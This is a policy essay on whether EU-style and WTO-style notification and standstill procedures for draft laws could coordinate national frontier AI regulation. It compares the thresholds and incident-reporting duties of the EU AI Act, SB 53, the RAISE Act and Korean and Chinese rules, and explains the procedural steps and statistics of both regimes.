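# Notification and standstill procedures as a model for coordinating national AI laws

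## Notification, standstill and the frontier AI laws they might coordinate

A notification and standstill procedure is an agreement among states to share draft rules before adopting them. Each state sends its draft to the other states or to a common body (the notification), and may not adopt it for a fixed period while the others read and comment (the standstill). The European Union has had a binding procedure of this kind since 1983. It covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how it is made, and certain rules on online services. The standstill lasts at least three months. Members of the World Trade Organization follow a weaker version based on comment periods.

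A householder replacing a shared fence might do the same on a small scale by sending the neighbours a drawing (the notification) and promising not to dig for a month (the standstill). One neighbour may object to the height. Another may have been about to order a different fence and will be glad to find out before the posts go in. After the month, the householder can still build, perhaps from a revised drawing.

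Frontier AI laws place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are a candidate for notification and standstill procedures because several governments are writing them at once for the same few companies. Two of those governments, California and New York, are not states under international law, which complicates any agreement among countries.

### A pause on one draft

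A standstill delays a single draft law for a few months and then expires. It superficially resembles a moratorium, which stops a whole class of laws and is familiar from American debates about AI law. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The clause would have blocked good and bad laws alike, and it gave nobody a draft to comment on.

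The other device is federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws. It removes the states' power to legislate on all or part of a subject until the national legislature restores it. Pre-emption also varies in strength. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for a federal floor that leaves states free to add stricter rules (ARI, 2026). A standstill is milder than even a floor, because the notifying state keeps its full power to adopt the draft once the period ends, unless the agreement gives objections further force.

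### The laws in force and the bills behind them

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the test. The law presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of computing. The Commission can also designate other models whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has crossed the threshold or is going to, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and they may argue that their model is an exception. (The Act calls this message a notification as well. It goes from a company to a regulator and has nothing to do with notifying draft laws.)

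Developers in this class must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists them: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

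In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to its guidance, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or require the developer to withdraw a model. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

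The Omnibus restates in a recital that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and this matters more for coordination than the new dates do. Since the Act already sets common rules for these models, the EU would probably enter any procedure on frontier models as one legislator with one draft to send, whereas on most products it acts as 27 legislators.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds and safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency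 Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and California is already moving beyond disclosure. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch", an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024. On 18 November, the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. If a foreign ministry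 aligns its draft law with SB 53 today, the draft may differ from California's rules again within a year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that much of its text, including its thresholds, be replaced with language from SB 53. One remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference while SB 53 was still a bill.

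South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the science ministry has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Most of the Act concerns "high-impact" uses, labelling and support for industry, but Article 32 covers frontier systems. It requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks across the system's life, set up a way of handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds other criteria.

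China has no single frontier AI law. It regulates generative AI through rules on services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model or the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) cites Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures, which requires a provider that finds unlawful content to promptly remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, adds that the rule is about controlling information and is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. The article calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no threshold or deadline for frontier developers.

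The United States has no federal frontier AI statute. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three serious frontier bills proposed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws.

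The bills differ in other respects. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme that requires approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It began in the summer as H.R. 9925, and Trahan has since revised it; *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the earlier version. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

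Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A notification procedure that covered only draft statutes would miss both the administration's current practice and the audit deadline.

### Where the laws differ

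| Law | Who is covered | What must be reported | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Serious incidents and corrective measures | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Critical safety incidents; internal-use risk assessments from large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; assessments every three months |
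| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Results of risk assessment and safety management | No incident deadline in the Act itself |
| China, Interim Measures | Public generative AI services of any size | Unlawful content and user misuse | "Promptly" |

The most visible difference between the laws is in their thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but under none of the other compute thresholds. A small Californian company that trains a very large model avoids SB 53's heavier duties because of its revenue, while the EU's classification has no revenue test. The thresholds can also change. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the EU figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it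 can do so without new legislation from the Parliament and Council.

Differing definitions are a bigger problem, because two laws can use nearly the same word for different events. Suppose that someone steals the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. Under the EU's code, the developer has five days to report the theft as a serious incident. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the same developer may not have to report it to California. California (2025) also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, by reference to a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, whereas one death is enough to trigger a reporting deadline under the EU code.

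The drafting history of the figure of 50 bears on the case for notification. When SB 53 was still a bill, MultiState gave the number as 100 and said incident reports would go to the attorney general. Both provisions changed before adoption. A government elsewhere that had copied the draft definition to match SB 53 would now have a threshold twice as high as the one in the law.

Among the laws now in force, the table shows few clear cases in which obeying one government means disobeying another. A company that faces deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, for example, can meet both by reporting within 72 hours, though this is a nuisance, particularly if the two regulators want different forms and the facts are still coming in. The pending laws could produce real conflicts. The AI Office can already request access to a model in order to evaluate it. If the SAFE AI Act passed and the US government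 then treated its own evaluators' findings, or access to the model itself, as a matter of national security, a developer might be unable to answer both authorities. This is a guess about drafts that may never become law, but such a conflict would be easier to fix in a draft than after it is enacted.

Countries don't need to remove every difference between their AI laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries build the same standard into their own laws. This is much less demanding than harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with one common rule, and it is a more plausible aim for governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. The paper also describes a dilemma for anyone drafting a rule where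 many already exist. Writing a distinct rule may improve on the existing ones but gives people another set of requirements to deal with, while copying a rule is simpler but entrenches any flaws it has.

### Three races

An "AI race" in regulation can mean, among other things, a race to legislate first, in which states hurry to adopt their own rule so that others must adapt to it. Moving first brings an advantage, because once a company has built its reporting system around one law, it will lobby the next legislature to copy that law, and the next legislature has good reasons to agree. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes SB 53 as the winner of such a race, and New York's later decision to rewrite much of its Act in California's language supports that description. Ziosi et al. (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment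 for International Peace, also expect California's choices in implementing the law to have consequences around the world. None of this proves that California hurried *because* of New York. California's legislature works to a fixed calendar, and the bill had a predecessor from 2024.

In the race to loosen rules, states weaken or withhold rules to attract or keep AI developers. Faveri and colleagues call the companies' side of this venue shopping. The evidence for this race is thinner and, for late 2026, points partly the other way. Winshell reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53, but such lobbying can succeed without competition from another jurisdiction. The recitals of the EU's Digital Omnibus attribute its apparent loosening to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready, and the Omnibus left the frontier duties unchanged. Meanwhile, California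 is reviving an idea that its governor once vetoed, and Hashim and colleagues call the absence of pre-emption from all three federal bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A procedure designed mainly to stop a race to the bottom would therefore fit the politics of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

Most safety arguments are about the race among developers, in which companies release stronger models sooner, and test them less, because their competitors do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report in which Brussels warns of this race in the present market.

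A procedure between states can directly affect the first of these races. The notifying state cannot adopt its draft during the standstill, and the others learn of it while they can still influence it or prepare their own, so a few months' lead is worth less. States might then compete to notify first instead. The procedure can only partly affect the second race. A state can be required to circulate and explain an amendment that weakens a law, but it has nothing to notify if it drops a bill or never writes one. The procedure could affect the race among developers only through the laws that result, because companies do not notify foreign parliaments of their models. A standstill that delayed a good law might even make that race worse for a while. Long delays can occur without a standstill too. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months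 after passage.

### Calls for coordination in 2026

Several governments and the United Nations have asked for more coordination this year. A duty to notify draft laws would fit easily into these requests, but so far nobody seems to have included one.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It has no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres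 called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). In all three, governments would share information about models, incidents and risks, but the reported terms include no provision for sharing draft laws or waiting before adopting them.

Uuk describes a renewed EU push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and an open letter that asks the EU to back a Canadian proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. *Part 4* (2026), by the law firm RPC, lists the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance among the existing forums. The Dialogue is meant for governments to exchange practices, and will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. RPC names the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the main binding treaty. Of these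 efforts, the convention comes closest to requiring states to report their rules to one another, but its parties first have to report on how they have carried it out within two years of joining, when the laws in question have usually passed.

Britain is already holding back an AI law, although no procedure requires it to. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This delay has no fixed end and no draft for other countries to read, both of which a notification and standstill procedure would provide.

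## How a draft passes through the EU procedure

The EU procedure grew out of an agreement of 28 May 1969, in which the six states that then made up the European Community promised to notify the European Commission of certain draft rules and to wait before adopting them. They amended the agreement in March 1973, but the European Parliament and Council later wrote in *Directive 98/34/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998) that the time limits had "proved inadequate". Other governments needed longer to examine a draft together, and the Commission needed longer to prepare a common rule where the subject called for one.

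In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, merely because it was weaker than German rules required. According to the European Commission's guide to the procedure, *Single Market Transparency Directive*, the Commission built a new policy on that ruling. Member states would accept products lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community (mutual recognition), the Community would write common rules only for important sectors, and the Commission would examine national rules before they could become barriers to trade. The Council adopted Directive 83/189 in March 1983 to provide for this examination. Until then the Treaty had offered only infringement proceedings, which start after a rule is in place and which member states rarely bring against each other.

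The first version of the procedure left out food, farm products, medicines and cosmetics. Many national barriers turned out to be in those sectors, and neither the Commission nor the other states had known of them in advance. Later amendments, chiefly in 1988 and 1994, added more products, as well as measures that push companies to follow a specification without strictly requiring it. In 1998 the EU extended the procedure to "Information Society services", meaning services that a customer requests individually, at a distance and by electronic means, normally for payment. National rules on these services could split the market just as product rules had, and governments have had to notify them since August 1999.

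By 2015 the text had gone through so many amendments that the EU re-enacted it in one piece for clarity, as *Directive (EU) 2015/1535 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015). The steps below come from this version.

Governments took fourteen years to get from a political promise to a binding directive, even with a common court and legislature to help them. The directive binds only national governments, so the AI Act, as EU legislation, did not have to be notified under it. Italy did notify its national AI bill.

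### Sending the draft

A government must notify a draft technical regulation while the text is "at a stage of preparation at which substantial amendments can still be made". If it waits until the text is politically settled, the other states' reactions come too late to change it.

The government sends the draft with its reasons for wanting the rule, and includes the parent law if the draft can't be understood without it. If the draft bans or limits a chemical or other product on health or environmental grounds, the government also sends the available data on the product and its substitutes, the effects it expects, and a risk analysis where appropriate. The Commission has also invited governments to attach impact studies. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)788* (2017), they did so for 356 notifications in 2014 and 2015, about a quarter of the total.

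If a draft merely adopts the full text of an international or European standard, the government only has to identify the standard. It does not have to notify a draft at all if the draft carries out a binding EU act that already lays down the specifications. These rules give states a small practical reason to use a common text where one exists.

Ireland's notification 2026/0135/IE is a fairly ordinary example. The European Commission's public entry, *Public Health (Alcohol) Act 2018 (Sale and Supply of Alcohol Products) (Amendment)* (2026), concerns supermarket loyalty cards. Irish regulations of 2020 already prohibited shops from awarding loyalty points on alcohol. Some schemes now give cardholders a discount instead, and the new draft would ban that too.

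The entry lists the Tobacco and Alcohol Control Unit in Dublin and, as the contact point, the National Standards Authority of Ireland. Most of the entry gives reasons for the draft, nearly all of them about health. For example, Ireland reports that the number of off-licences almost doubled between 2003 and 2021 and that 51% of people who drink do so at a harmful level. The entry does not discuss the effect on sellers or producers from other member states, which the other governments are supposed to examine. Ireland also marked the draft as having no "TBT aspects", so it presumably saw no need to put it through the WTO procedure too.

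### The three months

The Commission must pass the draft to the other member states immediately. It also publishes the draft in TRIS, the procedure's free public database, and has it translated into the EU's official languages. A notifying state can ask for confidentiality if it gives reasons.

The standstill runs for three months from the day the Commission receives the draft. The European Commission (2026) confirmed receipt of the draft Irish regulations on 13 March and gave 16 June as the end of the period, probably because 13 June was a Saturday. Ireland could not adopt the draft before 16 June. The directive blocks only adoption, so a ministry can keep consulting and redrafting during the standstill, and a parliament can keep debating a bill.

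The Commission and the other member states can respond to a draft on an equal footing. Governments thus agreed to let their neighbours influence their legislation while it was still in draft, which was unusual when the procedure began and which the Commission still describes as revolutionary. Several countries outside the EU take part in a simplified form: Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Türkiye, as well as the United Kingdom for Northern Ireland. The EU and the first four of these can only comment on each other's drafts. A group of countries with separate legislatures that wanted to coordinate AI laws would probably start from something closer to this simplified form than to the full procedure.

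Companies, associations and individuals can respond too. Since June 2016 anyone has been able to submit a contribution through the TRIS website during the standstill, and can ask that only the Commission see it. The European Commission's *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)* reports only 611 contributions in the year to September 2025, concerning 94 notifications.

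A private contribution does not change the length of the standstill. A company that wants a longer delay has to persuade the Commission or a government to act. The CSNA, an association of Irish newsagents and convenience stores, tried this with a different Irish bill, on nicotine products. It pointed out that the Commission was planning to revise EU tobacco law, and that a state must hold back its draft for 12 months if the Commission announces in time that it intends to legislate on the same matter.

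### Comments and detailed opinions

Governments and the Commission can respond to a draft in two main ways, the milder of which is a comment. The notifying state must take comments into account "as far as possible" while preparing the rule, but it need not reply, and the standstill stays at three months. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* describes comments as suitable for a draft that appears to comply with EU law but needs clarification.

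A detailed opinion is a formal objection. The Commission or a member state issues one when it thinks the draft may obstruct the free movement of goods or services, or the freedom of companies to establish themselves in another member state. It must do so within the first three months.

The first is a longer standstill, which under Article 6 lasts six months in total for most product rules and four months for rules on online services and voluntary agreements to which a public authority is a party. These periods run from the day the Commission received the draft, so the end date is the same whether an objection arrives in week two or week twelve. If another government had sent a detailed opinion on the Irish loyalty-card rule, Ireland would have had to wait until mid-September. For a rule on an online service notified on the same day, the wait would have ended in mid-July.

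The notifying state must also report to the Commission on what it proposes to do about the objection, and the Commission comments on that report. If the draft is a rule on services and the state cannot follow the opinion, it must, where appropriate, explain why.

After a detailed opinion, the state can still adopt the draft unchanged once the six or four months are over, and the Commission can start infringement proceedings if it still thinks the draft is unlawful. The Commission has a stronger power to block a draft for 12 to 18 months where the EU is preparing a common rule on the same subject. If the Commission says nothing about a draft, it has not approved it and can still take decisions about it under other EU laws.

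The grounds for a detailed opinion would need rewriting before this model could be used for frontier AI, because the directive is about barriers to trade. If a member state drafted a rule on advanced models that other member states considered dangerously weak, they could send comments. Weakness alone would not justify a detailed opinion, because a lax rule usually makes it easier for foreign companies to enter the market. The objecting states would need to show an obstacle to free movement or, on the Commission's broader summary, a conflict with existing EU legislation. An AI agreement that copied Article 6 word for word would therefore let states object to strict laws but give them very little basis for objecting to lax ones.

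### When the draft changes

The procedure is partly meant to prompt changes to drafts. If a state makes changes that significantly alter a draft's scope, bring forward its timetable, add requirements or make existing ones more restrictive, it must notify the draft again and a new standstill begins. Without this rule, a government could notify a mild text, wait three months and adopt a much stricter one. The Court of Justice applied the rule to timetables in *Ivansson*, holding that a state must notify a draft again if it significantly changes when the measure will take effect. The European Commission summarises the case in its report on 2014 and 2015.

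Like the grounds for a detailed opinion, the list is aimed at barriers to trade. A government that softens a requirement during the standstill does not have to notify again, unless the change also significantly alters the draft's scope. This is sensible for trade in goods, since a softer rule is usually a smaller barrier. It also means that a concession to a critic does not delay the notifying state by another three months. Article 7 similarly exempts amendments that only remove a trade barrier at the Commission's request. The same arrangement would suit frontier AI less well, because a state could notify a law with mandatory testing, drop the testing after a developer complained, and adopt the rest without telling the other states about the change until afterwards.

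### Why the final text goes back to Brussels

After adopting a rule, the state must send the Commission the final text without delay. If it abandons the draft instead, it must tell the Commission so that the file can close. A reference to the directive must appear in the adopted rule or accompany its official publication.

The final text lets the Commission and the other governments check whether the notifying state took their reactions into account. Without it, they would have to find the adopted law in that state's official journal, often in another language, and compare it with the draft themselves. The European Commission's *Acknowledgement of receipt of the final text* (2026) shows this last step for an Austrian draft notified in 2025. In it, the Commission offers to send members the text on request.

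This is one of the weaker parts of the procedure in practice. Of the 787 notifications in the year to September 2025, only 240 (30%) had a final text. The European Commission acknowledges that some of the others were probably still going through national parliaments, but it also tells member states that they must address the low figure. An outsider looking up a particular draft may therefore find the objections to it but not the result.

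### How many drafts, and how many objections

Member states and the other participating countries have notified 20,284 drafts since 1998. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)481* (2022) give totals for 2016 to 2020, and its *Statistics on technical regulations notified in 2023 under the 2015/1535 notification procedure* (2024) covers 2023, the most recent calendar year with official statistics. The Commission's single market scoreboard has newer figures, which run from October to September.

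| Period | Notifications | Detailed opinions from the Commission | Detailed opinions from member states | Comments from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 (five years) | 3,553 | 212 | 243 | 1,291 |
| 2023 (EU member states only) | 762 | 19 | 17 | 128 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 787 | 40 | 43 | 129 |

Formal objections are uncommon. In the latest period, 787 drafts drew 83 detailed opinions, and because several governments can object to the same draft, at least about nine in ten drafts drew none. The rate was higher in 2016 to 2020, at roughly 13 detailed opinions per 100 drafts, and fell to about 5 per 100 in 2023 before rising again. The Commission says it is concerned about the recent increase in its own reactions. A low rate is hard to interpret, because ministries may write more careful drafts when they know others will read them, or reviewers with 15 new drafts a week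 may let some problems through.

Most notified drafts have little to do with technology. In 2023 construction accounted for 168 notifications and agriculture for 126, while online services accounted for 49. Greece sent the most drafts (90, of which 80 were about construction), and Malta sent none. The European Commission had already noted wide gaps between countries in 2014 and 2015, and doubted whether some governments were notifying everything they should. It suspected that some national authorities forgot to allow for the three-month standstill when they planned new rules.

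A procedure for frontier AI laws would receive far fewer drafts than the EU procedure, probably a few dozen a year even if it covered agency rules as well as statutes, so reviewers could read each one properly. Each draft would also matter more to the governments involved than an Irish rule on loyalty cards, so a larger share would probably attract objections.

### Plans to change the procedure

The Commission has been considering a reform since 2025 but had proposed nothing by early December 2026. Deb and McManus (2026), in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, trace the idea to the 2025 single market strategy, in which the Commission committed itself to a "Single Market Barriers Prevention Act" based on an assessment of how well the existing tools work. The European Commission was more cautious in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026),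 published on 4 November, saying that it "will consider a measure on preventing single market barriers".

Deb and McManus give the third quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the measure. They think it may focus on the "Terrible Ten", the Commission's name for ten barriers it considers especially harmful to business. It is unclear whether the measure would amend the directive, replace it or apply alongside it. Parliament and Council would still have to agree on any new law, so governments will probably still be using the 2015 text well after 2027.

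Meanwhile, the Commission has tried to make the existing rules work better. On 29 April 2026 it published guidance on notification duties and on proportionality, the principle that a national rule should go no further than its purpose requires. The guidance, described in the European Commission's *Commission aims to tackle ‘Terrible Ten’ Single Market barriers by publishing guidance* (2026), does not change the directive.

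The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), published a day earlier, contains a more radical idea. When the Commission drafts future EU laws, it will consider requiring states to notify national drafts, which would then undergo a *binding* assessment of their compatibility with EU law. States would have to fix any problems before adoption, so the assessment would come close to a power to refuse drafts rather than only delay them. The Commission has limited the idea to areas that the existing notification systems do not cover, so it would not alter the procedure described here.

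The Services Directive, a separate EU law with its own notification system, is already a partial precedent. Under it, the Commission can issue a decision asking a state not to adopt, or to abolish, certain new restrictions on setting up a service business. In the year to September 2025, member states sent 65 notifications under the directive that needed full assessment, and eleven of the 27 sent none. The Commission commented eight times and issued no decisions.

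## How a draft passes through the WTO procedure

The WTO procedure applies to far more governments than the EU procedure and requires less of them. Its rules are in the TBT Agreement, which is part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. The WTO has more than 160 members, including the EU, China, South Korea and the United States, so every government with a frontier AI law is either a member or part of a member. The TBT Agreement covers goods but not services, so it excludes much of what those laws regulate, but someone designing a procedure for AI laws could use its steps without limiting them to goods.

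*Transparency obligations under the TBT Agreement* (Prévost, 2013) describes the treaty's insistence on transparency as important and perhaps underestimated. It quotes an OECD study which concluded that openness while governments design, finalise and apply their rules does much to identify and address trade barriers. Governments therefore have a reason to show each other their drafts even when no one can stop a draft.

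### Which drafts a member must notify

Under Article 2.9, a member must notify a draft technical regulation if the draft may significantly affect other members' trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from it. A country therefore has no duty to notify if it writes the international standard for bicycle helmets into its law, or if its helmet rule is unusual but affects almost no imports.

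Few international standards cover frontier AI issues such as how quickly a developer must report stolen model weights, so nearly every draft would meet the condition about standards. A state's duty to notify would then depend mostly on the draft's expected effect on trade, which the state judges for itself. The EU procedure, by contrast, requires a member state to notify a draft technical regulation whether or not it expects any effect on trade.

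The TBT Committee, where WTO members meet to oversee the agreement, has advised them to count increases in imports as well as reductions, so a member may have to notify a draft that loosens a rule. This would help against a race to loosen rules if other governments had a reason beyond trade to object.

Article 3 partly solves the problem that California and New York are not states under international law. A member must also notify technical regulations from the level of government directly below the central one, such as US states, unless their content is substantially the same as that of a national rule it has already notified. The WTO Secretariat's guide *Commenting on a TBT Notification* (2024) adds that members may require foreign governments to discuss such a rule through the central government. A Californian draft would thus depend on federal officials, who might oppose it, to send it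 out and pass back the replies.

### From early notice to final rule

The notifying government must publish an early notice that it plans to introduce the regulation, so that interested parties abroad can learn of it. While it can still amend the draft and take comments into account, it must also notify the other members through the WTO Secretariat, listing the products covered and briefly stating the regulation's objective and rationale.

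Other members receive a short form rather than the draft itself, though most notifications now include a link to the text. If a member asks for a copy of the draft, the notifying government must, whenever possible, point out the parts that deviate in substance from international standards. The duty to mark deviations would be worth copying for frontier AI laws. If states had to mark where their definitions differ from those in existing laws, readers could see that two statutes treat the theft of model weights differently without comparing them line by line.

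Language is a greater obstacle than in the EU procedure, where the Commission has drafts translated. The WTO circulates the notification in English, French and Spanish, but the draft is normally available only in the notifying member's own language. Developed countries must translate it into one of the three languages on request, or summarise it if it is long. The WTO guide advises governments that need a translation to arrange one promptly, because the comment period keeps running while they wait.

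Each member has an enquiry point, an office that answers questions about its technical rules and usually handles comments. Officials and companies can follow new notifications on ePing, a public website. A company can draft its own comment but normally submits it through its government's enquiry point. In the United States, companies have to give the enquiry point their comments at least two business days before the deadline, according to guidance from the standards agency NIST.

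Other governments can use comments to ask what the draft means, request the evidence behind a requirement, warn of a side effect or propose different wording. The notifying government must discuss comments on request and take the comments and discussions into account, but it does not have to adopt any suggestion. According to the Secretariat's guide, governments that have commented should expect a reply no later than when the next version of the rule appears.

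The guide uses Switzerland's stricter energy standards for household appliances as its example of how to handle comments. Two members commented on the draft, and Switzerland answered both in writing. It later added a document to its original notification that explained how it had dealt with the comments, summarised the amendments and gave the location of the final text. The comments did not appear on ePing, so Switzerland did not publish its replies there either, and outsiders can read only its account of the exchange.

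The guide also suggests what to do when several governments are planning similar rules. If a comment reveals an unexpected effect on trade, the notifying government can ask the commenter for permission to share it with the others. This is voluntary, and the guide mentions it only briefly, but it would be valuable for AI laws. If one country found a flaw in another's draft incident-reporting rule, ministries elsewhere could learn of it before copying the rule.

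After adopting a rule, a member must publish it and allow a reasonable interval before it enters into force so that foreign producers can adapt. The TBT Committee interprets this interval as normally at least six months, unless a delay that long would defeat a legitimate objective. WTO judges relied on the six-month figure when they ruled against the United States in a dispute over clove cigarettes.

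### Why the comment period is not a standstill

The treaty requires members to allow "reasonable time" for comments but doesn't specify how long. WTO records show that in 1982 the committee under an earlier agreement recommended at least six weeks. The current recommendation is at least 60 days, and the Committee encourages members to allow 90 if they can. It particularly encourages developed countries to allow more than 60 so that developing countries have time to respond. A member facing an urgent problem can allow less time or none.

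A government that adopted a draft the day after notifying it would probably break the treaty, since nobody would have had a reasonable time to comment. The treaty otherwise sets no minimum wait before adoption, and the 60 days for comments are only a recommendation. Neither the Secretariat nor the Committee can extend the wait or block adoption. A member that needs longer can ask for an extension, giving its reasons and a new date, but the notifying government need not agree. It can also ignore comments that arrive after the deadline.

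| | EU procedure | WTO procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the draft | The European Commission, which passes it to the other member states | The WTO Secretariat receives a short notification and circulates it; members follow a link to the draft or request a copy |
| Who may object | The Commission and member states; companies and individuals can send contributions | Any WTO member; companies usually go through their own government |
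| How long the wait is | Three months; four or six after a detailed opinion; 12 to 18 if the EU is preparing a common rule | "Reasonable time" for comments, with at least 60 days recommended; then normally six months between publication and entry into force |
| What an objection does | A detailed opinion lengthens the standstill and requires an answer | The notifying member must take it into account and discuss it on request, but the timetable stays the same |

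The two procedures also delay a rule at different points. Suppose South Korea notified a draft to the WTO on 1 March and followed every recommendation. The comment period would end on 30 April, and if the government adopted and published the rule on 1 May, it would take effect on 1 November. An EU member state that notified the same draft to the Commission on 1 March could not adopt it until the beginning of June, but the EU directive would not then require it to give companies time to prepare.

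Most of the WTO delay therefore comes after the text is final. This gives a developer time to set up a new reporting system, but it does much less for a foreign government that wants to change the rule. It also barely reduces the incentive to legislate first, because a state that adopts early can present its law as the model for others before it takes effect.

### Raising a specific trade concern

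If a government gets no reply to its comments, or finds the reply unsatisfactory, it can ask for bilateral talks or raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee, which meets about three times a year. The member that raised the concern explains its objection, other members can speak in support, and the member whose rule is at issue responds. The minutes are public. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, notes that the two members act as complainant and respondent, much as in a dispute, and that others can join in only on the complainant's side.

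Most concerns are about measures that governments have not yet adopted and put into effect, so there is often still time to change the text. Most concerns also combine complaints about procedure with complaints about the rule itself. Procedural complaints may be about a missing notification, a missing translation or too little time to comment. Complaints about the rule may be that it discriminates against imports or restricts trade more than necessary.

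The Committee does not rule on who is right. If the responding member refuses to change its draft, the complainant can raise the concern again at the next meeting, and some members do so for years. According to a WTO report of November 2025, members discussed 201 concerns in the Committee in the year to mid-October. The WTO classes 11 of these as "persistent", meaning they have come up at least 16 times. At three meetings a year, that takes more than five years. By then the rule has usually been in force for some time, and the complainant is trying to get it amended or applied less strictly.

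A member can also take the matter to the Council for Trade in Goods, the body above the Committee, or start a formal dispute, without first raising a concern. Lachmann counts 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, of which 11 led to findings under it. Members had also raised all 11 as specific trade concerns, in one case only after starting the dispute.

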